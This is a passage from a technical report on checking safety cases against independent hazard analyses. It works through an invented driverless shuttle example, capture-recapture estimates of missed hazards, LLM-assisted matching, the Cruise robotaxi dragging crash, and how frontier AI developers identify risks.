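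**A control needs to be added because none exists.** Hospital staff unfold and fold the shuttle's wheelchair ramp by hand. The reference analysis lists the hazard of the shuttle leaving while someone is still on the ramp. The safety argument does not mention the ramp, which the manufacturer fitted after finishing the fault tree. An inspection shows that nothing stops the shuttle from moving with the ramp down.

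A claim written at this point would be false, so the manufacturer first has to fit a sensor and an interlock. Until it does, a second member of staff stands by the emergency stop whenever somebody uses the ramp. Once the interlock has passed its tests, the manufacturer can add the claim and an indicator, such as the number of times the shuttle moves with the ramp down.

The shuttle makes an emergency stop whenever its software is unsure about an obstacle, and the safety argument treats stopping as safe. The independent hazard analysis includes standing passengers who fall during these stops. Engineers need several weeks to find out how hard the shuttle can brake without throwing people over, and whether gentler braking would endanger pedestrians. They should monitor passenger falls directly while they repair the argument.

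While waiting for the results, the operator can start counting falls and emergency stops that happen with people standing, and can ask passengers to sit down. The count is temporary, with an end date and a named person responsible for the missing claim. Without these, the operator could easily keep counting falls for years and never repair the argument.

The argument has a claim about battery fires, with cell temperature as its indicator, but the reference has no matching entry because the STPA team left the battery controller out of its diagram. The team corrects the reference by adding the controller and analysing its commands. This produces a new scenario in which the controller cuts the power to prevent a fire, and the electric doors stop working and trap the passengers. The argument does not cover this scenario. The team puts it on the dated list of later additions, so the figure of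 54% still describes the original comparison.

**One option is to accept the gap and record the reason.** According to the reference, a helicopter landing at the hospital could blow debris at the shuttle. The landing pad is 300 metres from the route, and staff have never seen debris travel nearly that far. The hospital's safety manager decides that no new control or indicator is needed. The manufacturer adds the hazard to the argument as an accepted risk, with the manager's name, the reason, and the changes that would reopen the decision, such as a new landing pad or route.

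The four matched but unmonitored items need less work. For example, the claim that staff clean the sensors every morning already has evidence, so the operator only needs to add an indicator, such as the number of shuttles that leave before anyone signs the cleaning record.

### Why an indicator needs a claim

Adding an indicator is usually quicker than repairing an argument. The shuttle's operator could add an indicator for each of the 18 missing claims within a month, without writing any of the claims. It would then have indicators for 44 of the 48 reference entries, or 92%, but the argument would still have the same 18 gaps.

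An operator might count passengers who fall even though the safety case makes no claim about standing passengers. Under UL 4600, that count would only be a KPI. Without the claim, nobody has to show that the shuttle brakes gently enough, and the operator has no basis for choosing a threshold, so may pick a number slightly above last month's. If the count crosses that threshold, no claim becomes false, and every emergency stop still counts as safe in the argument. A count of zero may reflect good design or just a quiet month.

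It would also fail Denney and Pai's consistency test, which requires the argument to contain the reason for each indicator. Reviewers can expose the problem by reporting the argument's coverage and the operator's monitoring coverage separately, because indicators added without an argument would raise only the second figure. In the shuttle example, of the 48 reference entries, the argument covers 30 (63%) and the operator monitors 26 (54%).

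The count of falls is still worth having because it may reveal injuries before the argument is ready, but it cannot replace the missing claim.

### Tools for counting and matching

Earlier work has also proposed measuring an argument against something outside it. The slides *Automated Assurance Cases Why and How* distinguish internal measures of an argument's quality, such as how many claims are fully developed, from external ones, such as how many hazards it covers. *AdvoCATE*, by Denney, Pai and Pohl, defines both kinds for a tool that helps people build safety cases. In its unmanned aircraft example, 157 of 220 claims (71%) were developed.

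They also define a measure for coverage of the hazards from the hazard analysis, similar to the 30 out of 48 in the shuttle example. But the tool could calculate only some of the measures, and the aircraft results don't include hazard coverage.

Some tools find entries with missing links. *SafetyLens* (2020) shows how an engineer could find a vehicle project's malfunctions that have no hazardous event attached, then look for the same malfunctions in an earlier project. The tool finds shared entries by checking which ones are in both projects' sets. This works if a company reuses its own entries, but two independent teams will rarely write identical ones.

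Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, ran into this problem when they compared STPA results from different language models. Their first method compared identifiers, and it reported 100% disagreement when two models had given the same controllers different names. They replaced it with a measure of shared words:

similarity = words in both entries ÷ words in either entry.

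This measure ignores common words such as "the", and a score above 0.4 can count as a match. "Passenger trapped by closing door" and "doors shut on someone boarding" have no exact words in common, so they score 0. "Shuttle brakes for pedestrians by day" and "shuttle brakes for pedestrians by night" share three words out of five and score 0.6, although the difference between them could be a serious gap. Tetteh and colleagues also tried comparing sentences by meaning. For most types of entry, this gave a match rate 43 to 61 percentage points higher than comparing words did. They call this rate an upper bound that other matching methods should approach. But a looser method can also produce false matches, so a higher match rate is not always more accurate.

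### Matching with language models

A language model can judge whether two entries match. Researchers usually report its accuracy as precision, the share of its proposed matches that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct matches that it finds.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could link hazards to losses, using 75 pairs from Leveson and Thomas's STPA handbook. The model found every link in the handbook, and its precision ranged from 50% to 100% across five systems. Some of its apparent errors were valid links missing from the handbook, such as the one in the radiation therapy example between the exposure of a non-patient and the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient". Reviewers should therefore check their own answer as well as the model's when the two differ.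 The task was easier than a cross-check, however, because the hazard and loss in each pair came from the same example and used the same vocabulary.

Linking different kinds of document is harder. *TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) tested whether models could link requirements to the parts of a design that fulfil them. On an aerospace dataset, GPT-4o-mini had 52% precision and 59% recall without worked examples. If a model with that precision proposed 30 matches in a safety case, about 14 would be false, and each of those could hide a gap.

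Shared wording caused some of the errors. One requirement called for software to fill a ring buffer, a kind of temporary data store, and one part of the design described how a ring buffer tracks its contents. The model linked the two, but the people who labelled the data did not.

Alturayeif and colleagues then changed the question from whether the design "fulfils" the requirement to whether it "directly" fulfils it. Precision rose from 38% to 49% in their development tests, and recall stayed at 56%. But with a later version of the question that also included "directly", a small Llama model rejected almost every pair and found only 6% of the links. Reviewers should therefore test their wording on the model they plan to use.

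The models in *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025) had high precision, but their recall ranged from 47% to 75%. For a cross-check, this is better than the reverse, because people will examine the entries that the model fails to match. Alturayeif and colleagues rank their results by a score that favours recall, which makes more sense for tracing requirements than for finding gaps.

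Models can also judge quite well whether two descriptions refer to the same hazard. In *EMBGuard* (2026), GPT-4o did this for household hazards, and its kappa with the majority view of human judges was 0.90. It tended to give too much weight to objects and positions. For example, it treated paper caught between the plates of a hair straightener and a straightener lying on a document as different hazards, while people saw the same fire risk in both. For a cross-check, GPT-4o's answer may be more useful, because the two scenarios need different controls. A guard that keeps paper out of the plates would not protect a document under a hot straightener.

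High agreement can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a model gives the same answer as the reviewers for 45 of the shuttle's 48 entries, or 94%. If its three errors are all false matches, it has marked three of the 18 missing claims, or 17%, as present. *EmbodiSafety* reports this kind of error separately, as the share of human-rejected answers that the model accepts. Reviewers can calculate the same figure from a sample they have already matched by hand.

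Most of these results come from models released in 2024. Newer models are much more capable, so the percentages are probably out of date, but the types of error are still worth checking for. Yu and colleagues had models review whole safety cases and found them useful as assistants, though they tended to invent problems or make comments too general to act on. It makes sense to have the model propose matches and quote the passages it relied on, while people confirm each match and search the argument again for every unmatched item.

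### How the comparison goes wrong

It is a bad sign if every reference entry matches a claim. If the shuttle's reviewers accepted "the shuttle avoids collisions" as an answer to every scenario with an impact, most of the 18 gaps would disappear. They can look for overly broad claims by counting how many reference entries each one matches. If one claim near the top of the argument matches 15 entries, somebody should check its evidence against each of them.

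A direct test is to remove five claims from the reviewers' copy of the argument, choosing claims that each have a clear counterpart in the reference. The reviewers should report those five counterparts as gaps. If they match them to other claims instead, they are matching too loosely.

If almost nothing matches, the two lists are usually at different levels of detail. The reviewers should go back to the third step before reporting 40 missing claims.

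Reviewers can also remove gaps from the results by ruling them out of scope. If they excluded 15 of the shuttle's 18 missing claims, only 33 reference entries would remain. Coverage would rise from 54% to 26/33, or 79%, without any change to the shuttle or its argument. When this happens, the exclusions are usually dated after the matching. Reasons such as "not credible" or "the operator's responsibility" are another sign. If another organisation really is responsible, the reviewers should be able to name it and the document in which it accepts that responsibility.

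The people who wrote the argument should not decide the matches alone. They know what they meant by each claim and can easily read that meaning into words that don't express it. Yu and colleagues point out that authors may assume reviewers know the system as well as its developers do, when most know much less. An operator who takes over the shuttle in five years will also lack the developers' knowledge. The writers can help by pointing to passages in the frozen text, but a match that depends on something they have to add in conversation is a gap.

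A reader can often tell from the records when the authors have had too much control. They may have settled every disagreement in the argument's favour, or given "implicitly covered" as the reason for many matches. To prevent this, the third person should come from neither team and should write down why each disputed entry does or does not match.

Finally, the work can turn into a paperwork exercise, which Hawkins lists among the weaknesses of current safety cases. Suppose the shuttle's manufacturer responds to 18 missing claims by writing 18 new ones within a week, without running a test, visiting the hospital or changing the vehicle. The document would then match the reference, but the shuttle could still drive off with the ramp down.

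## How much a second analysis finds and how much both miss

The driverless shuttle, whose reference analysis found 18 missing claims, is an invented example, so it doesn't show how much a second analysis finds in practice. Several researchers have compared hazard analyses of the same system, but few counted what each method found alone. Even when a second analysis finds many new hazards, both analyses will miss some. A simple calculation can roughly estimate how many, and experience in operation eventually reveals some of them.

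### The FAA-sponsored evaluation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored an evaluation of STPA that comes close to a cross-check. Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, describe how about 20 experts learned the method in workshops and then applied it to real systems that other teams had already assessed by the standard methods. The experts came from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, the UN's civil aviation body ICAO, and NASA. The evaluation compared both sets of results with problems that had appeared when the systems were in use, which neither group had known about.

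The experts found safety-critical flaws that the original teams had overlooked. Events in service had shown that these flaws were real, so finding them is better evidence than a longer list of hazards would be. More than 80% of the participants had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment, so they knew the standard methods well. All of them thought STPA was better for identifying assumptions about people and automation.

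However, the comparison used flaws that were found after the standard methods had passed the system, so the standard methods had missed all of them and STPA could not do worse. A fairer test would also include flaws that the standard methods had caught, to see how many STPA missed. It would also include systems that had run for years without trouble, to see how many false alarms STPA raised.

Thomas and Van Houdt don't report how many flaws the participants found or missed. Their main results are answers to survey questions, such as whether STPA would improve aviation safety. On every question, more than two-thirds of respondents gave the same answer, but agreement among people who have just taken a course is weak evidence of what the method can do. Most also believed that STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice. They answered after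 discussing what had gone wrong with the aircraft, and some had missed part of the discussion.

Neither author was neutral. Thomas wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, and Van Houdt was one of the project's two FAA sponsors. The five bodies took no official position on STPA, and nobody tried the method on a complete certification project.

### Cases from the aviation industry

Thomas and Van Houdt also summarise earlier uses of STPA in aviation. The most persuasive example involves a Rolls-Royce engine control system. Engineers had designed it, assessed it by the standard process and flown it for two years before anyone applied STPA. The analysis found a way for a single cause to defeat several parts of the system at once, along with 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, and the company had to make several late design changes.

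Other aircraft had control systems with the same purpose, approved without STPA. On two later occasions, one of these systems shut down both engines when it should not have. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the causes were ones STPA had identified years before, including missing requirements and pilot actions that nobody had anticipated. Unusually, the prediction came before the events, but it was made for a similar system, and the judgement that the causes matched is largely Thomas's own.

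Thomas also ran a comparison in which separate teams of professionals applied STPA, fault tree analysis and FMEA to the same cooling system. None of the teams knew about the incidents that had occurred in service, and only the STPA team found the design flaws behind them. This comparison is fairer than the FAA's because all three methods started afresh, but it still covers only one system, which was known to have failed.

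The largest percentage comes from a study of a drone that detects and avoids other aircraft. Johnson, working with MIT and the US Air Force, compared STPA with a functional hazard analysis, which asks what happens if each function of a system fails. Separate expert teams had carried out the two analyses. Johnson sorted the ways in which several controllers can coordinate unsafely into nine types. The functional analysis had nothing on five of them, which accounted for about 45% of the known scenarios. Within the other four types, it missed 55% of the scenarios that STPA had found. Together, that comes to

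45% + (55% × 55%) = 75%.

The comparison behind the three-quarters figure favored STPA, which supplied the list of scenarios and so could hardly miss any. The study was also about coordination, which Johnson had extended STPA to cover. Thomas and Van Houdt give no figure for what the functional analysis found and STPA missed.

A team at the helicopter maker Bell planned to add its STPA results to its existing functional hazard analysis, but some of the unsafe behaviour did not fit because the standard format allowed only certain kinds of cause. A company could therefore find a hazard and have nowhere to record it in the documents that support its safety case.

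Most of these cases come from yearly workshops on STPA, where people who tried the method and found nothing new are unlikely to speak. Some successes probably go unreported too, because, as the FAA's participants pointed out, a company has little reason to show regulators new problems that a standard assessment would not have revealed.

### Comparisons that give the older methods a chance

Sulaman and colleagues analysed a car's collision avoidance system with both STPA and FMEA. They report 13 hazards found by both methods, nine found only by STPA and eight found only by FMEA. A recount from their table, with each broad STPA hazard that matched two FMEA hazards counted once, gives 11 found by both, 11 found only by STPA and eight found only by FMEA. Both counts total 30 hazards, and in each count both methods missed at least a quarter of them.

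The hazards that only one method found don't divide as neatly as the theory behind the methods suggests. Only STPA found that the car might brake unnecessarily. Only FMEA found that switching between manual and automatic braking might fail, although STPA is meant to examine such transfers of control. FMEA also found that an attacker might impersonate one of the car's sensors. STPA's clearest advantage was that it explained causes in more detail, especially those involving missing or late signals.

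Neither method produced a hazard that Sulaman and colleagues classified as human error. They suggest this is because the system involves little human input. But the system warns a driver and waits for a response before braking, so a driver who has learned to ignore the warnings looks like an obvious human-error hazard that both analyses may have missed.

One person carried out each analysis, so the differences may come as much from the analysts as from the methods. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, while the STPA analyst had about five years in research.

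*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reduced that problem by rotating the analysts. The experiment divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS. The students had two hours of training in each technique and two hours to write safety requirements for the software. The table shows the averages.

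| Technique | Share of all requirements produced | Share of requirement types covered | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 |

A requirement type was a kind of problem, such as a missing input or a wrong output. STPA came first on both measures. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which normally means the share of everything there is to find that a method finds. But here the three averages add up to exactly 100%, so a requirement that two techniques both produced seems to count twice in the total. If all three had produced the same 20 requirements, each would have scored 33%. The experiment therefore shows which technique produced the longest list, but not how many requirements it found that the others missed.

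In the nuclear industry, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, compared six approaches to analysing digital control systems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Minutes of the ACRS DI&C Subcommittee Meeting* (2015) record EPRI's finding that no single method was sufficient and that analysts had to combine several. The four main methods were event trees, which trace what can follow from an initial event, two forms of FMEA, and STPA. The minutes give no counts of what each method found. Sandia National Laboratories later combined STPA with fault trees in a method called HAZCADS.

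*A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method* has a design that other researchers could copy. Two teams analysed the same planned autonomous ship separately, each with its own method, so that neither analysis could influence the other. The study compares how complete the results were and how much effort they took, and it too recommends combining the methods.

In the studies that compared STPA fairly with the older methods, it usually found more but missed some of what they found. An operator can therefore reasonably expect an STPA to add something to an argument based on FMEA, and has nearly as good a reason to try FMEA or a barrier register if the argument is based on STPA.

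### Differences between teams using the same method

Some of what a second analysis finds may come from using different analysts rather than a different method. Sulaman and colleagues accept that two analysts who start from the same information are very likely to get different results, because every stage of the analysis involves judgement.

The student experiment gives some idea of the size of the effect. Each technique had only three results, one from each group, so the published mean, median and standard deviation are enough to work out all three:

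| Technique | Share of types covered by each group, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| STPA | 60%, 70%, 80% |
| FMEA | 50%, 60%, 80% |
| Fault tree analysis | 30%, 30%, 60% |

The best FMEA did as well as the best STPA and better than the other two STPAs. On average, STPA was seven percentage points ahead of FMEA, but the FMEA results differed from each other by up to 30 points. Part of that spread is due to the groups analysing different systems. Still, someone who saw only one group's FMEA and one group's STPA could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which method was better.

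Thomas reports more consistency among trained practitioners. The Rolls-Royce engine control system later became a test case for people with standard STPA training, and they consistently found its flaws. This doesn't show that their complete lists would have agreed, because those flaws may be ones that STPA makes easy to see.

An operator can test with little effort how much a single analysis is likely to miss. Two members of the reference team separately analyse the same part of the system, such as one controller and its commands, before seeing each other's work. If their lists differ a lot, a single pass through the rest of the system will probably miss a lot too.

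### What a second analysis costs

In the student experiment, STPA took 23% longer than FMEA and produced 36% more requirements, or slightly more per hour. The difference in time might have been larger without the 120-minute limit, because the students spent an average of 116 minutes on STPA and some groups might have continued.

Professionals have reported a much bigger gain. The defence company L3Harris found relevant hazards six times as fast with STPA as with its standard techniques, according to Thomas and Van Houdt. This is one company's experience, and the rate depends on what it counted as relevant. L3Harris also had trouble training people without an expert instructor.

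The experienced facilitator that STPA needs is likely to be the scarcest resource. Thomas and Van Houdt report that even the FAA did not have enough staff with practical experience, and FAA participants thought the agency would need a few certified facilitators of its own just to review companies' submissions. An operator who can't find a good facilitator may get more from a careful FMEA or a barrier register than from a poor STPA.

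A project also has to pay for the design changes that the analysis leads to. Rolls-Royce had to change a design that had been flying for two years, which would have been easier while the design was still on paper. The findings are more valuable, and cheaper to act on, if the second analysis starts before the design is final.

### Estimating what neither list contains

A Boeing team applied STPA to software that moves an aircraft's control surfaces during test flights. The chief pilot had asked them to prove that they had thought of everything that could go wrong. The analysis found many new scenarios, even though crews had already used the system for similar tests. It could not prove that the team had thought of everything, because no list of hazards shows what is missing from it.

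Two lists can at least support an estimate. Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many animals there are when they can't see them all at once. Suppose they catch 40 fish in a pond, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 48 fish, and 30 are marked. That is 62.5% of the second catch, so about 62.5% of all the fish in the pond should be marked. Since there are 40 marked fish, the pond should hold about 40 ÷ 0.625 = 64 fish.

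The shuttle example has the same numbers. The argument's 40 items are the marked fish, the reference's 48 entries are the second catch, and 30 are in both:

*N* = 40 × 48 ÷ 30 = 64.

The two lists contain 58 different items, so about six are missing from both. The unmatched items give the same answer more directly:

missing from both = (argument only × reference only) ÷ shared = 10 × 18 ÷ 30 = 6.

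Even if every assumption behind the formula were true, chance alone would give its estimate a wide margin of error. For the shuttle, a 95% range runs from zero to about 12 missing items.

The assumptions are rarely true. The formula treats every hazard as equally easy to find and supposes that finding it in one analysis has no bearing on finding it in the other. But some hazards are obvious to everyone. Suppose that 20 of the 30 shared items are like this, such as the shuttle hitting a pedestrian. Any competent team would list them, so they give no information about how well either team finds obscure hazards. Without them, the argument has 20 items, the reference has 28, and they share 10:

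20 × 28 ÷ 10 = 56.

Adding the 20 obvious items back gives a total of 76, so the estimate of missing items rises from six to 18, although the lists haven't changed. Knight and Leveson's programmers tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. If hazard analysts tend to miss the same difficult hazards, the simple formula will underestimate how many are missing.

Methods that look in different places cause the opposite error. Suppose a system has 100 hazards: 50 component failures and 50 unsafe interactions. An FMEA finds 40 of the component failures and 10 of the interactions, while an STPA finds 10 of the component failures and 40 of the interactions. Each list has 50 hazards. If the overlap within each group is what chance would produce, the lists share eight component failures and eight interactions, or 16 in all. The formula gives

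50 × 50 ÷ 16 = 156.

The two lists together contain 84 different hazards, so only 16 are missing, but the formula gives an estimate of 72 missing. Applying it separately to component failures and interactions would give the correct total of 50 hazards of each kind. The reviewers would have to sort the entries into groups first, though, and small groups make the estimates less reliable.

A cross-check is prone to both errors, because the reviewers choose a reference that differs from the argument and some hazards are hard for anyone to find. The errors act in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. A hazard that neither method could find is worse, because it does not appear in any of the counts.

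Matching mistakes also have a large effect. If five of the shuttle's 30 matches are false, the estimate of what is missing from both lists rises from six to 15 × 23 ÷ 25, or about 14. Loose matching therefore also makes this estimate too low. Counting conventions affect it too. In the collision avoidance study, the published figures give 9 × 8 ÷ 13, or between five and six missing hazards, while the recount from its table gives 11 × 8 ÷ 11, or eight. The missing hazards might involve the driver, but nobody could learn that from either estimate.

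Software engineers use the same method to estimate how many defects inspectors missed in a program or document. With only two or three inspectors, it tends to underestimate, because some defects are hard for everyone to spot. A cross-check has only two lists, and hazards are harder to count than defects, so there is little reason to expect better results.

The calculation takes a minute and is still worth doing, provided the safety case doesn't state the result as a fact, such as "six hazards remain". The reviewers should mark which shared items any competent team would have listed, then repeat the calculation without them. For the shuttle, they could report that between six and 18 items may be missing, and that the true number could lie outside that range. A small overlap means either that many hazards are still missing or that the methods find different kinds of hazard, and either is a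 good reason to look further. A large overlap is reassuring only if many of the shared hazards were hard to find.

### Learning about shared omissions from operation

Once the operator has fixed the gaps found by the cross-check, the remaining omissions will mostly show up as surprises. Ratiu and colleagues propose meta-SPIs, which monitor the set of indicators itself, so that someone notices these surprises. The first meta-SPI raises an alarm when the system causes a loss but no lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold.

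The second meta-SPI can give an alarm before any loss occurs, when an indicator for a claim high in the argument crosses its threshold while all the indicators below it stay within theirs. Suppose the shuttle's argument has a high-level claim that the vehicle keeps a safe distance from pedestrians, and the indicator counts how often it stops less than a metre from somebody. The count starts to rise, but the sensors, brakes and video connection are all within their limits. An investigation finds that the electric shuttle is so quiet that blind patients step out in front of it, though it has always stopped in time so far.

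An alarm like this does not prove that both analyses missed the hazard. The investigators should look for it first in the argument and then in the frozen reference:

- If the argument has a claim about it, the claim either has no indicator or has one that did not react.
- If only the reference has it, somebody made a false match, ruled it out of scope or accepted the risk.
- If neither has it, both analyses missed it.

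Each result needs a different fix. When both analyses miss a hazard, the operator should add it to both documents and ask why both teams overlooked it. For instance, if neither team spoke to any blind patients, they may have missed other hazards for the same reason.

Two more of the proposed monitors help with this. One detects when high-level failures keep surprising the operator even after it has added new indicators. That pattern suggests the argument is missing a whole area, and a new reference analysis using a different method may be a better response than another indicator. The other detects alarms whose cause nobody can find. For example, the nuclear regulator's minutes describe a control system at a test reactor in Idaho that went through about 10,000 simulated accidents and once failed to send the shutdown signal. Engineers repeated that test about 100 times and could not reproduce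 the failure. Without a monitor for unexplained results, people would be tempted to forget such an event.

Operating experience can also provide a rough check on the capture-recapture estimate. Suppose the shuttles have 20 different kinds of incident and near miss in their first year, and 18 of them are on the combined list. That is 90%, close to the 91% (58/64) that the simple formula implies. But with only 20 kinds of incident, the true share could plausibly be as low as 68%. The check also over-represents common events, which the analysts were most likely to think of.

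The meta-SPIs are untested, and they depend on honest reporting, because a near miss that nobody records cannot set off an alarm. They are also slowest to reveal the most serious hazards. If an omitted hazard kills someone once in every 500 years of driving by one shuttle, a fleet of 10 would have about a 10% chance of revealing it through a death in the first five years. If the same hazard causes 100 near misses for every death, the fleet should have about 10 near misses in that time. The operator would then have a good chance of finding the hazard before anyone dies, as long as someone counts near misses and investigates the ones that no indicator predicted.

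## Applying the check to driverless vehicles and AI models

Makers of driverless vehicles have done more than most to tie indicators to claims, because UL 4600 calls for it. An October 2023 crash in San Francisco involved a hazard that such indicators could easily miss. For general AI models, a reviewer may struggle to find a list of indicators and an independent list of hazards to compare.

### The Cruise crash

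Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless robotaxis in San Francisco. After one was involved in a crash, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from the two firms' reports. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favorably as possible.

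A woman was crossing the street against the signal and stopped partway because oncoming traffic blocked her path. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, and she ended up in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet before it detected a slipping wheel and stopped. If it hadn't detected the slip, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

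The pullover was a safety measure meant to get the car out of traffic after a collision. Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists the three errors Exponent did find: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own location. In STPA's terms, a controller with a faulty process model gave an unsafe command, and the rest of the car carried it out correctly.

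### Whether Cruise had analysed the hazard

Both investigations excluded safety engineering practices from their scope, so they do not settle whether Cruise had analysed the danger of driving off with a person under the car. Some clues suggest that it had, and others that it had not.

In its recall notice, Cruise told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that its software might make a car pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after some collisions, such as one with a pedestrian low on the ground. Cruise therefore seems to have designed its cars to pull over after some collisions and stay put after others. If so, somebody had recognised that moving could be dangerous. But the safeguard depended on the car classifying the collision correctly, and in this case the car classified a frontal impact as a side impact.

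However, Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian in this crash. If engineers had taken the same view beforehand, they might have dismissed the scenario as not credible and left it out of the argument.

They objected that the woman came to be in front of the car in an unusual way. An STPA would not have needed to predict that, because the analysts would have asked when the command "pull over after a collision" would be dangerous. An obvious answer is when someone is under the car, and a cyclist who falls at a junction could end up there without another car being involved.

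The table shows what an independent list would have needed to contain. The middle column comes from Koopman's account, and the other two are illustrations made with hindsight.

| Entry in the independent list | What happened | What an operator could monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The car moves after a collision while someone may be under it | It moved after a twentieth of a second | Moves after a collision before a remote operator has confirmed that the car is clear |
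| The car misjudges the type of collision | It classified a frontal impact as a side impact | Collisions that staff reclassify after watching the video |
| The car loses track of a person close to it | It lost track of the woman, and later failed to recognise her legs in a camera image | Pedestrians who disappear from tracking within a few metres of the car |
| Remote help comes too late | Staff connected within five seconds, but the pullover had already begun | Collisions in which the car moves before staff connect |
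| Nobody calls an ambulance | A bystander called, and there is no sign that Cruise or its contractors did | Time from an injury collision to the emergency call |

Most of these measurements would also work for minor collisions, which are much more common, so they could give a warning before anyone was badly hurt. The first measurement could have a threshold of zero. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, a shorter article by Koopman, lists waiting for remote confirmation as one way the dragging could have been avoided entirely.

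A car that waits blocks traffic, though Koopman thinks a brief wait is still justified. Cruise had already faced heavy criticism for stranded robotaxis, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced the design. An indicator of how quickly cars cleared the road would have counted the manoeuvre that injured the woman as good performance.

The first impact involved a different gap. The car had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide with each other. It could still have avoided touching her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. A claim that the car predicts its own collisions accurately would not cover this, so the argument would need a claim about how the car responds to a nearby collision.

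The last row of the table is about people, and Norwegian barrier management would be a good source for such entries. The remote assistance contractors in Arizona saw and heard what was happening almost immediately. Yet Cruise first classified the crash as minor, and its crisis team did not clearly establish that the car had dragged the woman until 3:45 the next morning. Staff had a response playbook but did not follow it because it was "too manually intensive". Under Havtil's approach, Cruise would have had to specify who passes on such information and how quickly, and to test this in drills.

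### How AI developers look for hazards

Developers of the most capable general AI models, often called frontier AI, have mostly set out their approach to safety in policies called safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many companies promised to publish one. The frameworks typically rely on capability thresholds. The developer decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, tests its models for them, and promises stronger safeguards if a model reaches the threshold.

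This approach depends on choosing the right abilities to test. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that developers mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic method for identifying hazards.

A larger assessment by the non-profit SaferAI, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), came to a similar conclusion. It scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The median score for risk identification was 16%, and the highest was 32%. No company scored above 10% on having a process to discover new kinds of risk. Nine of the 12 monitored only two to four kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control over a model, and most gave no reason for leaving out others.

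Some of the reasons companies did give for excluding risks would concern a reviewer. Cohere excluded nuclear and radiological risks, and the risk of models copying themselves, because it considered the research on them immature. Immature research is a reason to study a hazard further and doesn't show that the hazard is small. One of OpenAI and Meta's criteria for including a risk was that it must be measurable. This criterion helps when choosing indicators, but using it to select hazards removes the ones that no indicator will reveal.

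Stelling and colleagues scored companies on what they had published, so a developer with good but unpublished methods would score badly. They also helped set the standard they scored against, and SaferAI had contributed to one of the frameworks. Still, a reviewer outside the company has to work from the same documents.

Mylius's finding seems to hold in 2026 for at least one leading developer. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, after the SaferAI assessment, and now publishes Risk Reports covering all its deployed models. In the first report, Anthropic concentrates on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks" and explains why. Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic 2026) lists revised thresholds and new powers to request external review, but up to May it lists no new method for finding hazards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency but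 notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

### The EU Code of Practice

The biggest change since Mylius's study is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which requires developers who sign it to follow a structured process for identifying risks. The chapter is part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act. The underlying rules took effect in August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

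Developers compile a list of risks, starting from the types in an appendix and using research, information about similar models, and reports of incidents and near misses. Some risks are included automatically. Developers then analyse the nature and sources of each risk, decide which risks their model poses, and write scenarios for those. Their testing of the model must include open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behaviour.

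This is more systematic than a workshop, but it is closer to the prompt lists in UL 4600 than to an STPA, because developers do not have to diagram who controls what or examine each command. The code also applies to models rather than to complete AI systems, although developers should consider foreseeable surrounding software. It could therefore be hard to tell where a hazard that arises between a model and a customer's staff belongs.

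Before releasing a model, a developer must justify why its risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This requirement is close to Leveson's list of assumptions. It would be particularly useful in a cross-check because a reviewer could compare the stated conditions with an independent list of assumptions and check whether anyone is monitoring each one.

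### STPA for AI systems

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three systems: a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a program that learns how much insulin to give a patient, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew nine control diagrams, covering development as well as use, and wrote a guideline called PHASE based on their experience.

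Drawing the diagrams raised a problem that is less common in older systems: a component's role can change. The sepsis model advises doctors, but if a hospital requires them to act on its alarms, the model effectively controls them. An argument that describes the model as advisory would then be out of date, even if the software had not changed.

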